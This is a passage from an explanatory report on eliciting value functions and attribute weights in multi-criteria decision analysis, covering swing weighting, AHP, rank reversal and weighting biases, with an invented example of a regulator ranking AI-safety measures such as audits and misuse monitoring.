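The second answer gives the same equation, but with u(x₂) − u(x₁) in the brackets on the left. The right-hand side is unchanged, so the steps from 6 to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are equal in utility. Because p cancels out, it doesn't matter if people misjudge it, provided they do so in the same way each time. Two more questions gave x₃ and x₄, and the researchers set the utility of 6 years at 0 and that of x₄ at 1.

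| Utility by the tradeoff method | Years of life at this utility | Years at this utility by certainty equivalents | Utility of the tradeoff years by probability equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.875 |

These are averages for 41 people, of whom 20 also answered the probability questions. A similar experiment with money gave smaller gaps. The probability equivalents there were 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, and the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the tradeoff results. The researchers always asked the three sets of questions in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the differences.

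Errors of this size could change the ranking in the invented example, where monitoring would tie with audits if the value of its 25% cut rose by only 0.025, from 0.80 to 0.825. In the life-duration experiment, one level had a utility of 0.75 by the tradeoff method and 0.875 by probability equivalents, a difference five times as large.

One likely cause is that people treat certainty as special. Andreoni and Sprenger found that expected utility describes choices well when every option is uncertain, but fails near certainty for about 40% of their subjects. *Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) therefore compares gambles with other gambles. For example, an interviewer might ask the regulator what chance of a 30% cut is as good as a 50% chance of a 15% cut, if both gambles otherwise give a 5% cut. If the answer is 0.3, then 0.5 × u(15%) = 0.3 × 1, and the utility of a 15% cut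 is 0.6. These questions also don't depend on earlier answers.

Analysts can also correct answers afterwards. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, adjusted answers for known biases, which removed the gap between certainty and probability equivalents in their experiment. They suggest doing this when an analyst can't work through the inconsistencies with the person. Asking the same question twice will not reveal this kind of bias, because the person may make the same error each time. For example, people's direct assessments in *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, a study of air pollution policies, were stable over two weeks but could still have been biased.

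If experts supply a single best estimate for each level, as in the invented example, the ranking needs only a value function, so a short interview should use bisection and leave gambles out. Gambles are also demanding, even with the tradeoff method. In their life-duration experiment, Wakker and Deneffe excluded 13 of the 54 participants, mostly because answers were missing or inconsistent. They needed about 20 minutes per person to cover one attribute by two or three methods.

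### What a straight line can miss

A straight-line value function requires no questions and puts the midpoint for the cut in incidents at 17.5%. If the regulator's midpoint is actually 12%, and the curve is straight on either side of it, monitoring's value on incidents is 0.5 + 0.5 × (25 − 12) / (30 − 12) = 0.861. Monitoring's total then rises from 0.638 to 0.668 and overtakes audits, which stay at 0.650 because a 30% cut still has a value of 1. With this kind of curve, any midpoint below about 15.7% puts monitoring first.

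Another shortcut turns the midpoint into a smooth curve with one parameter:

v = (1 − e^(−az)) / (1 − e^(−a))

Here z is the level's position in the range, from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The curve is concave when a is positive and convex when a is negative, and it approaches a straight line as a approaches 0. A 12% cut is 28% of the way from 5% to 30%, so the analyst sets z to 0.28 and v to 0.5 and solves numerically for a, which is about 2.04.

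| Measure (invented figures) | Total with a straight line | Two lines meeting at 12% | Exponential curve through 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Misuse monitoring | 0.638 | 0.668 | 0.700 |
| Staged release | 0.550 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
| Incident reporting | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

Both curves are fitted to the same answer and rank monitoring first, but the exponential curve also moves staged release ahead of audits. To see which curve fits better, the interviewer can ask which level is halfway in worth between 12% and 30%. The two-line curve puts it at 21%, and the exponential curve puts it at about 18%.

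### Asking only about the attributes that matter most

Bergup and colleagues combined these shortcuts in their study of a German campus. They first obtained weights by swing weighting, in which participants judge how much it is worth to move each attribute from its worst level to its best. The 11 attributes fell into five groups, and the researchers used bisection only for the most important attribute in each group. They fitted exponential curves to those answers and assumed straight lines for the other attributes. Twelve people took part, but two answered together, so the study has 11 sets of preferences.

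Most of the measured curves were concave, so people cared more about an improvement when things were bad. The main exception was the primary energy factor, an environmental measure. Attributes that nobody asked about may also be concave, which is a reason to doubt the straight lines assumed for them. Bergup and colleagues recommend a thorough sensitivity analysis whenever analysts save time with such assumptions. At a minimum, the analyst should replace each assumed line with a plausible curve and see whether the top option changes.

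Their interviews also tested whether good results could make up for bad ones as freely as the additive model allows, and the stakeholders largely rejected this. The researchers replaced the weighted sum with:

V = (Σ wᵢ × vᵢ^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, this is the additive model. The researchers used γ = 0.2, which penalises options that do very badly on any attribute. In the invented example, with straight-line values, this gives monitoring 0.41, staged release 0.28, audits 0.19 and incident reporting 0.03. Audits fall to third because they do worst on cost.

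Raising the whole sum to the power 1/γ doesn't change the order, so the formula ranks options exactly as an additive model would if each value were first raised to the power 0.2. When outcomes are certain, then, the stakeholders may have objected to adding these particular curves, the problem Smith and Dyer describe, rather than to addition itself. If a stakeholder says an option is too bad on one attribute, the analyst should check the curve for that attribute before giving up the additive model.

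An attribute's weight is a good guide to whether to ask about it, but the options' levels on it also matter. The value function for outside checking cannot affect how audits and monitoring compare, because audits have the best level and monitoring the worst, so they score 1 and 0 on any curve. Monitoring costs $35m, the middle of the range, so the value function for cost can affect the comparison, and the two options tie if that level is worth 0.55 instead of 0.50. It still makes sense to ask about incidents first, because a change of 0.025 there is enough for a tie.

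### Rare, very large losses

A straight line is a reasonable approximation of utility over a short range, which is why Wakker and Deneffe used long life spans. An attribute that includes catastrophes has a very long range, and most results lie near one end of it. Experts also have to describe a rare loss by its probability, so the analyst averages over possible results and needs a utility function.

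In an invented example, the attribute is deaths per year, ranging from 0 to 10,000. One safety measure leaves ten deaths for certain, while another leaves a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and otherwise none. Both average ten deaths, so a linear utility function ranks them equally, although many people would find the second much worse.

An interviewer can check whether a stakeholder's utility is linear in deaths by asking, "Which is worse, a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths or a 1-in-100 chance of 1,000?" Both options have 10 expected deaths, so a straight line fits only if the stakeholder finds them equally bad. Neither outcome is certain, so the question avoids people's tendency to give certain outcomes extra weight, but they may still misjudge such small probabilities. A strong preference either way is better evidence against a straight line than a slight one.

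From this answer, the analyst learns that the line is wrong, but not what should replace it. Suppose the stakeholder's answers to further questions imply that 7,000 deaths are half as bad as 10,000. An exponential curve through that point makes the 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths about 2.8 times as bad as ten certain deaths. A power curve, in which harm grows as the number of deaths raised to a fixed power, makes it nearly 700 times as bad. If an attribute like this carries much weight, the analyst should ask about losses of the size the options could actually cause, even if that means using straight lines for all the other attributes.

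## Weights as trade-offs between ranges

A value function covers only one attribute. To add values across attributes, the analyst also needs to know how much of one attribute the regulator would give up for more of another. The analyst can't learn this by asking how important each attribute is. When asked about safety, most regulators will sincerely say that it matters more than anything else, but the analyst can't turn that answer into a weight.

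The four measures in the invented example cut severe incidents by between 5% and 30%, and the regulator values an improvement from a 5% cut to a 30% cut twice as much as saving $50m a year. If all four measures instead cut incidents by between 29% and 30%, and the value function were a straight line, the largest possible improvement would be worth one twenty-fifth as much. Saving $50m a year would then be worth 12.5 times as much as that improvement. The regulator would care about safety as much as before, but the choice between the measures would hardly affect safety.

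British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, makes the same point with the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a lot to the buyer, but it should get a low weight if every car on the list is about equally safe. According to *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting*, each weight in a weighted sum must be proportional to the worth of one unit of its value function. Since a value function runs from 0 to 1, one unit covers the attribute's whole range.

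Edwards's original SMART ignored this by having people score attributes by importance without mentioning ranges. He and Hutton Barron wrote in 1994 that this error made SMART "not intellectually acceptable", as quoted in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009). The error is easy to repeat, as Parnell and Trainor found when they taught engineering at the US military academy at West Point. Students would say they understood the role of ranges and then go back to weighting by importance.

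### A swing-weighting interview

Swing weighting builds the ranges into the question. The analyst begins with an imaginary measure that is at the worst level on everything:

"This measure cuts severe incidents by 5%, costs $60m a year, delays a release by 12 weeks and lets outsiders check 20% of compliance. You can move one of these to its best level. Which would you improve first?"

The regulator chooses to raise the cut in incidents from 5% to 30%, and the analyst gives that move 100 points. The analyst then asks which move the regulator would choose if that one were unavailable, and continues until all four are ranked. The analyst asks for ratings only after the ranking is complete, with questions such as "If going from a 5% to a 30% cut is worth 100 points, how many points is saving $50m a year worth?" The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision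 Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends ranking before rating because people who are asked again tend to give the same ranking but are less likely to give the same ratings.

| Move from worst to best (invented figures) | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in severe incidents, 5% to 30% | 100 | 0.50 |
| Cost per year, $60m to $10m | 50 | 0.25 |
| Delay to release, 12 weeks to none | 30 | 0.15 |
| Compliance outsiders can check, 20% to 80% | 20 | 0.10 |

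The points add up to 200, and dividing each by 200 gives the weights used so far. The analyst can also test the ratings by adding some of them together. Delay and outside checking together have 50 points, the same as cost, so the regulator should be indifferent between saving $50m a year and getting both of the other improvements. If the regulator would clearly prefer the saving, cost needs more points or the other two need fewer.

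Parnell and Trainor developed a version for groups that also records the reasons for the weights. They place each attribute in a grid according to how important it is to the decision and how much its levels vary. An attribute that is high on both must get more weight than any attribute elsewhere in the grid, and similar rules apply to the other cells. The first group to use the grid obtained its weights over a video link. But for a study of about 100 US Army bases, three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define "important" and "varies a lot". An analyst could do that work before a short interview, but with four attributes, asking about the moves directly is quicker.

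### When a new option changes a range

Suppose the regulator now considers a fifth option, a secure computing facility that costs $100m a year. This widens the cost range from $50m to $90m and leaves the other ranges unchanged. The regulator gave 50 points for saving $50m, or one point per $1m, so moving from the new worst cost to the best must get 90 points. The four moves now total 240 points, and the weights become 0.417 for incidents, 0.375 for cost, 0.125 for delay and 0.083 for outside checking.

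| Measure (invented figures) | Points before | Total before | Points after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 130 | 0.650 | 170 | 0.708 |
| Misuse monitoring | 127.5 | 0.638 | 167.5 | 0.698 |
| Staged release | 110 | 0.550 | 150 | 0.625 |
| Incident reporting | 90 | 0.450 | 130 | 0.542 |

Every measure gains 40 points, because each is now $40m further from the worst cost. The order stays the same, and audits still lead monitoring by 2.5 points. The facility can't come first, because it scores nothing on cost and could get at most 150 points even if it matched the best measure on everything else.

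If the analyst widened the range but left cost at 50 points, the $25m difference between audits and monitoring would count for 13.9 points instead of 25, which would inflate audits' lead to 13.6 points. The opposite mistake is worse in this case because it puts monitoring ahead of audits. If the regulator later drops the facility and the analyst returns to the old range but leaves cost at 90 points, monitoring scores 147.5, staged release 142, and audits and incident reporting 130 each.

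People who restate their weights after a range changes often adjust them too little, so the analyst should calculate the new points and ask the regulator to confirm them. The calculation assumes that a dollar saved is worth the same between $100m and $60m as it is below $60m. If that is doubtful, the analyst can ask how many points the extra $40m is worth. The answer adds the same amount to all four original measures, so it can't change their order.

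Another solution is to set a wide range before the interview, so that later options are likely to fall inside it. But if the range is much wider than the real options need, the stakeholder has to judge changes that none of them would produce.

### Trade-offs and prices

In the trade-off method, which comes from Keeney and Raiffa, the stakeholder gives no points at all. The analyst describes two imaginary measures that differ on only two attributes. One cuts incidents by 30% and costs $60m a year, and the other cuts them by 5% and costs $10m. The regulator prefers the first. The analyst then lowers its cut in incidents until the regulator finds the two equally good, which for this regulator happens at 17.5%. The gain in incidents then exactly makes up for the extra cost:

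w(incidents) × v(17.5%) = w(cost) × 1

With a straight-line value function, v(17.5%) is 0.5, so cost has half the weight of incidents. The same question should give 12.5% with delay in place of cost, and 10% with outside checking in place of cost. These three answers, plus the rule that weights sum to 1, determine all four weights.

The regulator only has to say what exchange would be acceptable, which is what a weight expresses. However, the analyst needs the value function for incidents to convert the answers into weights. If a 12% cut were the midpoint in value, as in an earlier variation of the example, an answer of 17.5% would imply that cost had 65% of the weight of incidents. Swing ratings don't have this problem because they use only the ends of the range, whose values are fixed.

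In pricing out, the analyst expresses every exchange in money by asking how much more a year the regulator would pay for each improvement. If the answers match the swing weights, and each dollar is worth the same, the regulator would pay $100m a year to go from a 5% to a 30% cut in incidents, $30m to remove a 12-week delay and $20m for the full improvement in outside checking. That is $4m per percentage point of incidents prevented, $2.5m per week and $0.33m per percentage point of checking.

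At these prices, audits are better than monitoring by the equivalent of $2.5m a year. They prevent five more percentage points of incidents, worth $20m, and improve checking by 60 points, also worth $20m, but they cause five more weeks of delay, a loss of $12.5m, and cost $25m more. A regulator can judge whether that sounds right much more easily than whether 0.650 should be larger than 0.638. However, some people refuse to put a price on harm, and $100m is well outside the original range of costs, so the analyst should also ask about smaller improvements.

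The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to leave cost out of the weights and compare it with the total benefits at the end, partly so that the results fit with cost-benefit analysis. In the example, audits would have 130 points of benefit and monitoring 102.5. The regulator would then decide whether 27.5 more points are worth $25m a year. This makes the choice clear, but the regulator must still make the same trade-off between money and everything else later in the interview.

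### Comparing attributes in pairs

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the 1970s, and the first Finnish water projects used it. For each pair of attributes, the stakeholder says which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 1 means equally, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more. The analyst enters the answers in a table called a matrix. If incidents get a 2 against cost, cost gets 1/2 against incidents.

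Leaving out the outside checking attribute keeps the matrix small. The regulator gave the other three attributes 100, 50 and 30 points. Rounded to whole numbers, the ratio of 100 to 50 is 2, of 100 to 30 is 3, and of 50 to 30 is 2.

| Invented figures | Incidents | Cost | Delay | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.540 |
| Cost | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.297 |
| Delay | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.163 |

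The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of positive weights that stays in the same proportions when multiplied by the matrix. With three attributes, the analyst can calculate them by multiplying the three numbers in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and dividing each root by the sum of the three roots. The swing points would have given 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167, so rounding has changed the weights slightly.

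The answers do not quite agree with one another. If incidents matter twice as much as cost, and cost twice as much as delay, incidents should matter four times as much as delay, but the matrix has a 3. To measure the disagreement, the analyst multiplies the top row by the weights and divides by the first weight:

λ = (1 × 0.5396 + 2 × 0.2970 + 3 × 0.1634) / 0.5396 = 3.009

If the answers are perfectly consistent, λ equals n, the number of attributes. The consistency index is (λ − n) / (n − 1), which here is 0.009 / 2 = 0.0046. Dividing this by 0.58, the average index for randomly filled matrices of this size, gives a consistency ratio of 0.008. Analysts usually accept a ratio up to 0.10 and ask the person to reconsider their answers if it is higher.

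Some large contradictions fall within that limit. If the regulator had said that cost matters four times as much as delay, the ratio would be 0.093 and the matrix would pass, although the other two answers imply a figure of 1.5. An answer of 5 would give 0.141 and fail. A good ratio also doesn't show that the weights are meaningful, because someone can give perfectly consistent answers when comparing "safety" with "cost" without knowing the range of either.

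The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei published in 2015, needs fewer comparisons. The stakeholder names the most and least important attributes, then compares the most important one with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important. In the example, the regulator would compare incidents with cost, delay and outside checking, then compare cost and delay with outside checking. The analyst then calculates the weights that minimize the largest difference between their ratios and the stakeholder's answers.

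| Attributes | AHP comparisons, n(n − 1)/2 | Best-worst comparisons, 2n − 3 | Swing ratings after a ranking, n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 9 |

The trade-off method also takes n − 1 answers, but the analyst may have to change a level several times to find each one. The figures for AHP cover only the weights. The original form of AHP also has people compare the measures two at a time on every attribute, which adds 24 comparisons for four measures and four attributes. However, extra comparisons can reveal mistakes that a minimum set of answers would not.

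Some questions are also harder to answer consistently than others. *Comparison of AHP with Six Other Selection Aids*, by Olson, Mechitov and Moshkovich, uses a classification by the decision researcher Larichev, who reviewed which judgements people can make without serious inconsistencies. He considered giving weights directly too demanding, although Olson and colleagues think swing weights help. He was unsure about AHP's ratios. People are fairly reliable at choosing between two options that differ on only two attributes. Olson and colleagues conclude that people find AHP and SMART easy to use, but that the results are not necessarily accurate.

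### The dispute over AHP

The best-known objection to AHP dates from 1983, when, as *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) explains, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding an option could reverse the order of the existing ones, even if the new option was inferior or nearly identical to an existing one. In the original form of AHP, the options' scores on each attribute have to sum to 1, so adding an option lowers the others' scores.

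Dividing the values on each attribute by their sum reproduces the effect in the invented example. (AHP comparisons would not produce exact zeros, but the division works in the same way.) Audits then total 0.282 and monitoring 0.275. If a second firm offers identical audits, monitoring moves into first place with 0.219, against 0.201 for each audit scheme. In the additive model used so far, adding the second firm would not change the scores.

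The two audit schemes now split the credit for preventing incidents and for outside checking. The cost scores stay the same because audits had no credit for cost to split. As a result, the implied value of cutting incidents by 30% instead of 5% falls from $96m to $68m a year, even though the regulator has not changed any answers.

Critics of AHP assume that a person's preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available, but its defenders reject that premise. *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) gives the example of a woman choosing between two hats in the only shop in town, who slightly prefers the first. If the shop assistant then finds a duplicate of the first hat, the woman may buy the second instead, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat.

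Her choice is reasonable, but she has the additional objective of owning a hat nobody else has. An analyst could add uniqueness as an attribute and lower the first hat's score when its copy appears. Saaty and colleagues object that every option's score would then depend on which others were on the list, contradicting the assumption that analysts can rate options independently. They are right that the analyst would have to redo the ratings whenever the list changed. But this does not justify a reversal when nobody cares about uniqueness. A regulator has no reason to think less of audits because two firms offer them, but AHP's original arithmetic still lowers their score.

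Vargas, in *Comparison of Three Multicriteria Decision Making Theories*, treats AHP and multiattribute utility theory as starting from different principles. AHP uses ratio scales, on which one option can be three times as good as another, and allows the ranking of existing options to change when others are added or removed. Multiattribute utility theory uses interval scales, on which only differences have meaning, and requires that ranking to stay the same. An interviewer can find out which principle the stakeholder accepts by asking, "If a second firm offered exactly the same audits, would you think better of monitoring?"

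Users of the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) often arrange attributes in groups, weight the groups, and then weight the attributes within each group. Nearly all published applications assumed that people could weight the groups without knowing what was at the lower levels. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argued that this assumption made the rankings arbitrary.

Suppose the regulator puts cost and delay in a group called "burden", with a weight of 0.40 (0.25 + 0.15), and developers then find a way to avoid delays under every measure. Delay no longer distinguishes the measures, so the analyst removes it. If burden keeps its weight of 0.40, all of that weight goes to cost, and staged release comes first with 0.67 against 0.60 for audits. But under the regulator's original trade-offs between incidents, cost and checking, audits still come first, with 120 points against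 110 for staged release. The group's weight should have fallen because its range had shrunk. The Government Analysis Function avoids this problem by working up from the attributes, with the analyst finding the most valuable move in each group and asking the stakeholder to compare those moves.

Thomas Saaty replied to Dyer in the same issue of *Management Science*, as did Harker and Vargas (1990) in *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer*. In their later essay, Saaty and colleagues insist that weights express importance, and criticise utility theorists for treating them as mere scaling constants. If all the options tie on an attribute, they say, the analyst should keep it, score every option zero on it and leave the weights alone. In the example, this keeps the weight on cost at 0.25 and audits in first place. It works because it preserves the exchange rate between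 cost and incidents, which is the purpose of a scaling constant. It doesn't help if a range shrinks without disappearing, or if nobody mentioned the range when asking for the weight.

The defenders also offer a practical solution to Belton and Gear's problem. In what they call the ideal mode, the analyst divides each score by the best option's score instead of by the sum. Options added later are compared only with that original best option, and can score above 1. Adding a copy of an option then has no effect on the others. Saaty and colleagues say that all the AHP software they know of includes this mode. A milder critique, *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP*, concludes that rank reversal does not by itself invalidate the method, but that users need to identify the situations where the method is suitable.

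Under either response, a stakeholder still doesn't know what "more important" refers to. Dyer's remedy was to combine AHP with multiattribute utility theory. In an interview, the simplest way to do this is to ask stakeholders to compare specific changes in the attributes instead of the attributes themselves: "Compared with saving $50m a year, how many times as valuable is it to cut incidents by 30% instead of 5%?" The analyst keeps the consistency check and gets weights that fit the additive model. The remaining objection to using this method in a short interview is the number of comparisons.

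### Comparing the methods in an experiment

*An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* notes that researchers had long disagreed about whether the choice of weighting method mattered much in practice. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight attributes for the US nuclear waste sites. They compared four methods: swing weighting, the trade-off method, pricing out, and the ratio method, in which people say how many times as important one attribute is as another.

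| Test | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | A person's rankings and numerical answers within one method | The trade-off method did worst |
| Convergence | Weights from different methods | Pricing out differed most from the others |
| External validity | The participants' weights and those of Department of Energy managers | Pricing out came closest |

Ratio and swing weights were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with each other. But they matched the managers' weights poorly, so Borcherding and colleagues doubted their usefulness. They recommended using the trade-off method and pricing out together, with an analyst helping people resolve inconsistencies in their trade-offs.

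The result against swing weighting is weaker than it seems. People can reasonably want different things, so no set of weights, including the managers', is the correct one. Critics of the site ranking thought cost had too much influence on it, so a method that leads people to think in dollars might match the managers' weights because both give cost too much weight. Agreement between ratio and swing weights is not strong evidence for either method, since both depend on numerical ratings and could share the same errors.

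The poor consistency of the trade-off method is more surprising, since each question involves only two attributes and people make such simple choices fairly reliably. People may find it hard to name the exact level at which two measures become equally good. An analyst can help by offering a series of choices that narrow in on that level, but this takes longer than asking for a number.

In an interview of an hour or less, the analyst can reasonably get all the weights by swing weighting and use the remaining time to test the trade-offs that matter most. For this regulator, that means testing the choice between audits and monitoring. At the stated weights, audits are better by the equivalent of $2.5m a year, so they should rank below monitoring if their cost rises from $60m to $65m. The analyst can ask which measure the regulator would choose at that price. If the regulator would still choose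 audits at $70m, the weight on cost is probably too high, or the weight on incidents or outside checking is too low.

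## Systematic errors in stated weights

If the regulator gives 50 points to saving $50m a year but would still choose audits at $70m, at least one answer is wrong. The error may be random, too high on one day and too low on another, or it may be a bias that pushes every answer the same way. Asking more questions reduces random error, because the mistakes tend to cancel in the average, but it may not reduce bias.

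Suppose the regulator's true figure for that saving is 50 points, the wording of the question adds 10 to every answer, and chance typically moves each answer by 10 in either direction. One answer then has a typical error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 points. Averaging four answers halves the random part, which reduces the typical error to √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 points. Averaging sixteen reduces it only to 10.3.

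A second interview a few weeks later has the same limit. It shows how much the answers change, but it can't rule out bias because people can repeat a biased answer. In the air pollution study, two weeks of stability was therefore only weak evidence about bias. People repeat their rankings more consistently than their ratings, so an analyst can trust the order of the attributes more than the points people give them.

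To detect bias, researchers change something that should either not affect the weights or shift them by a known amount, then check how people's stated weights change.

### Weights that ignore the range

When an attribute's range grows, its weight should grow with it. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little under both methods tested. On their index, where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, the results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, according to Monat (2009) in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

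Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Monat gives the index for each:

| Method | Index (1 = full adjustment) |
|---|---|
| Rating importance directly | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Trade-off method | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that the more a question makes people compare changes in one attribute with changes in another, the more they notice the ranges. This is a reason to prefer the swing and trade-off questions, although neither removes the problem.

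In the invented example, if the regulator keeps the old weights after the $100m computing facility is added to the list, audits lead monitoring by 0.761 to 0.693 instead of 0.708 to 0.698. The regulator's preferences haven't changed, but the narrow lead now looks wide. With the old weights, audits could cost up to $84.5m a year before monitoring overtook them, but under the regulator's actual trade-offs the limit is $62.5m.

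If the regulator later drops the facility, the weight on cost should fall from 90 points back to 50. Monitoring will wrongly stay ahead of audits unless that weight falls below 55. If the index is roughly the share of the required change that people make, the regulator would need an index of about 0.88 to cross that threshold. Even Fischer's best figure, 0.78, would leave the weight at 58.8 points.

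Monat gives a similar example with three cars priced between $15,900 and $16,100. The buyer gives price 70% of the weight and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The cheapest car is worst, or equal worst, on everything but price, yet it wins easily if the weights aren't corrected for the tiny price range. With the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, it still beats the most expensive car by 5.07 points to 4.94. With full correction, the most expensive car scores 8.21 and the cheapest 1.79.

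People may fail to adjust their weights to the range of the alternatives because they already have a range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suspected this after two experiments in which weights hardly changed. Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, five of which showed no sensitivity to range. The exception used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. A regulator who hears "cost" may likewise think of what regulation usually costs rather than what the four measures on the list would cost.

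*Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (Weber and Borcherding, 1993) reviewed the early evidence on this and, as Monat reports, advised analysts to avoid methods that rely on importance judgements. Monat thinks that conclusion is unfounded. He proposes keeping the importance judgements and changing the scales, so that 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best levels the person can imagine instead of the worst and best on the list.

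The advantage of Monat's proposal is that weights need not change when an option is added. But it works only if the scale covers the range the person had in mind when stating the weights, which the analyst can't easily check. Von Nitzsch and Weber also tried weights based on an intuitive range and found them no better than the others. In a short interview, it is safer to stick to swing questions and calculated adjustments, then check the result with a question about price, such as "Would you still choose audits if they cost $80m a year?"

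### Extra detail and nearly equal weights

The number of attributes under each objective also affects the weights. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) describes an experiment in which people weighted three objectives that were divided into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker for weights derived from judgements of whole options.

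*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) suggests that the splitting bias arises because people start by dividing the weight equally among the listed attributes, then adjust towards their real preferences but stop too soon. If so, splitting one attribute into several increases the total weight it receives.

Suppose the regulator's stated weights move only 70% of the way from equal weights to the true ones. Suppose also that someone splits cost into two attributes, developers' costs and the regulator's own, and that the measures compare in the same way on both.

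| Invented figures | True weights | Stated, cost on one line | Stated, cost on two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.410 |
| Cost (both lines together) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.295 |
| Delay | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| Outside checking | 0.100 | 0.145 | 0.130 |
| Total for audits | 0.650 | 0.630 | 0.595 |
| Total for misuse monitoring | 0.638 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

The extra line puts monitoring first. (Someone who gave every attribute exactly the same weight would be even more exposed to this.)

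Jacobi and Hobbs tested the idea on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes twice, once with the attributes grouped and once in a single list. The answers fitted the explanation, and the model could estimate what each person's weights would have been without the bias. But this correction needs two sets of weights from each person, and few short interviews have time for that.

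Some of the early evidence of weighting biases was weaker than it seemed. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen objected in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998) that researchers had drawn conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups, which tend towards even weights. If one person weights safety and cost at 0.7 and 0.3, and another at 0.3 and 0.7, both averages are 0.5, though neither person thinks the two are equally important. A later experiment, reported in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998), answered this objection by finding that regrouping the attributes also changed the weights of individual people.

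The general tendency to give attributes similar weights is called equalizing bias. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan studied it experimentally in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*. It is hard to measure because nobody knows what a person's weights ought to be. In *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making* (2021), Rezaei avoided this problem by asking students to estimate quantities whose true sizes he knew. The students overestimated the small quantities and underestimated the large ones, whether they used the scoring rules of SMART or of swing weighting. This is good evidence that such scoring flattens differences, at least when people judge sizes, but it does not show whether preferences are flattened by the same amount.

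Fischer's experiments offer weak evidence in the same direction. Trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than swing or importance ratings did. Fischer treats this as a second bias, in the trade-off method, but it could equally mean that the ratings spread weight too evenly across attributes.

An interviewer can prevent most splitting before the meeting by describing each objective in about the same detail and listing cost as a single objective. One question is enough to check for flat weights. The regulator's true points for cost, delay and outside checking (50, 30 and 20) add up to the 100 for incidents, so the interviewer can ask, "Would you rather have the full cut in incidents, or the best cost, no delay and the best checking all together?" If the regulator finds these equally good but has stated weights of 0.425 for incidents and 0.575 for the other three combined,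 the stated weights are too flat.

### Where the scoring starts

People who hear a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. McElroy and Dowd asked people how long the Mississippi is. Those who had first read "more than 200 miles" guessed 698 miles on average, and those who had read "less than 20,000 miles" guessed 10,021.

SMART starts respondents at 10 points and works up, while swing weighting starts them at 100 and works down. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (1997), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked people on the Internet to make up their own decision problems and weight the attributes by five methods, which gave different weights. Pöyhönen attributes the differences to the numbers each method suggests, and thinks many answers express only a ranking, which the analyst turns into precise weights by scaling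 them to sum to 1.

That alone can change the order in the invented example. Suppose a regulator is sure only of how the attributes rank and assigns points in steps of ten. Under swing weighting, the points are 100, 90, 80 and 70, and audits score higher than monitoring, 0.578 to 0.544. Under SMART, the points are 40, 30, 20 and 10, and monitoring scores higher, 0.620 to 0.567.

Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, ran the comparison with 146 university students in Tehran, who weighted cost, time, environment and comfort for a journey across the city. About 55% of them gave scores below 50 under SMART, against 17% under swing weighting. The researchers also had them use the best-worst method. These are the average weights of the 84 students who named the same most and least important attributes each time:

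| Attribute, by importance to the student | SMART | Swing weighting | Best-worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.425 | 0.367 | 0.555 |
| Second | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.240 |
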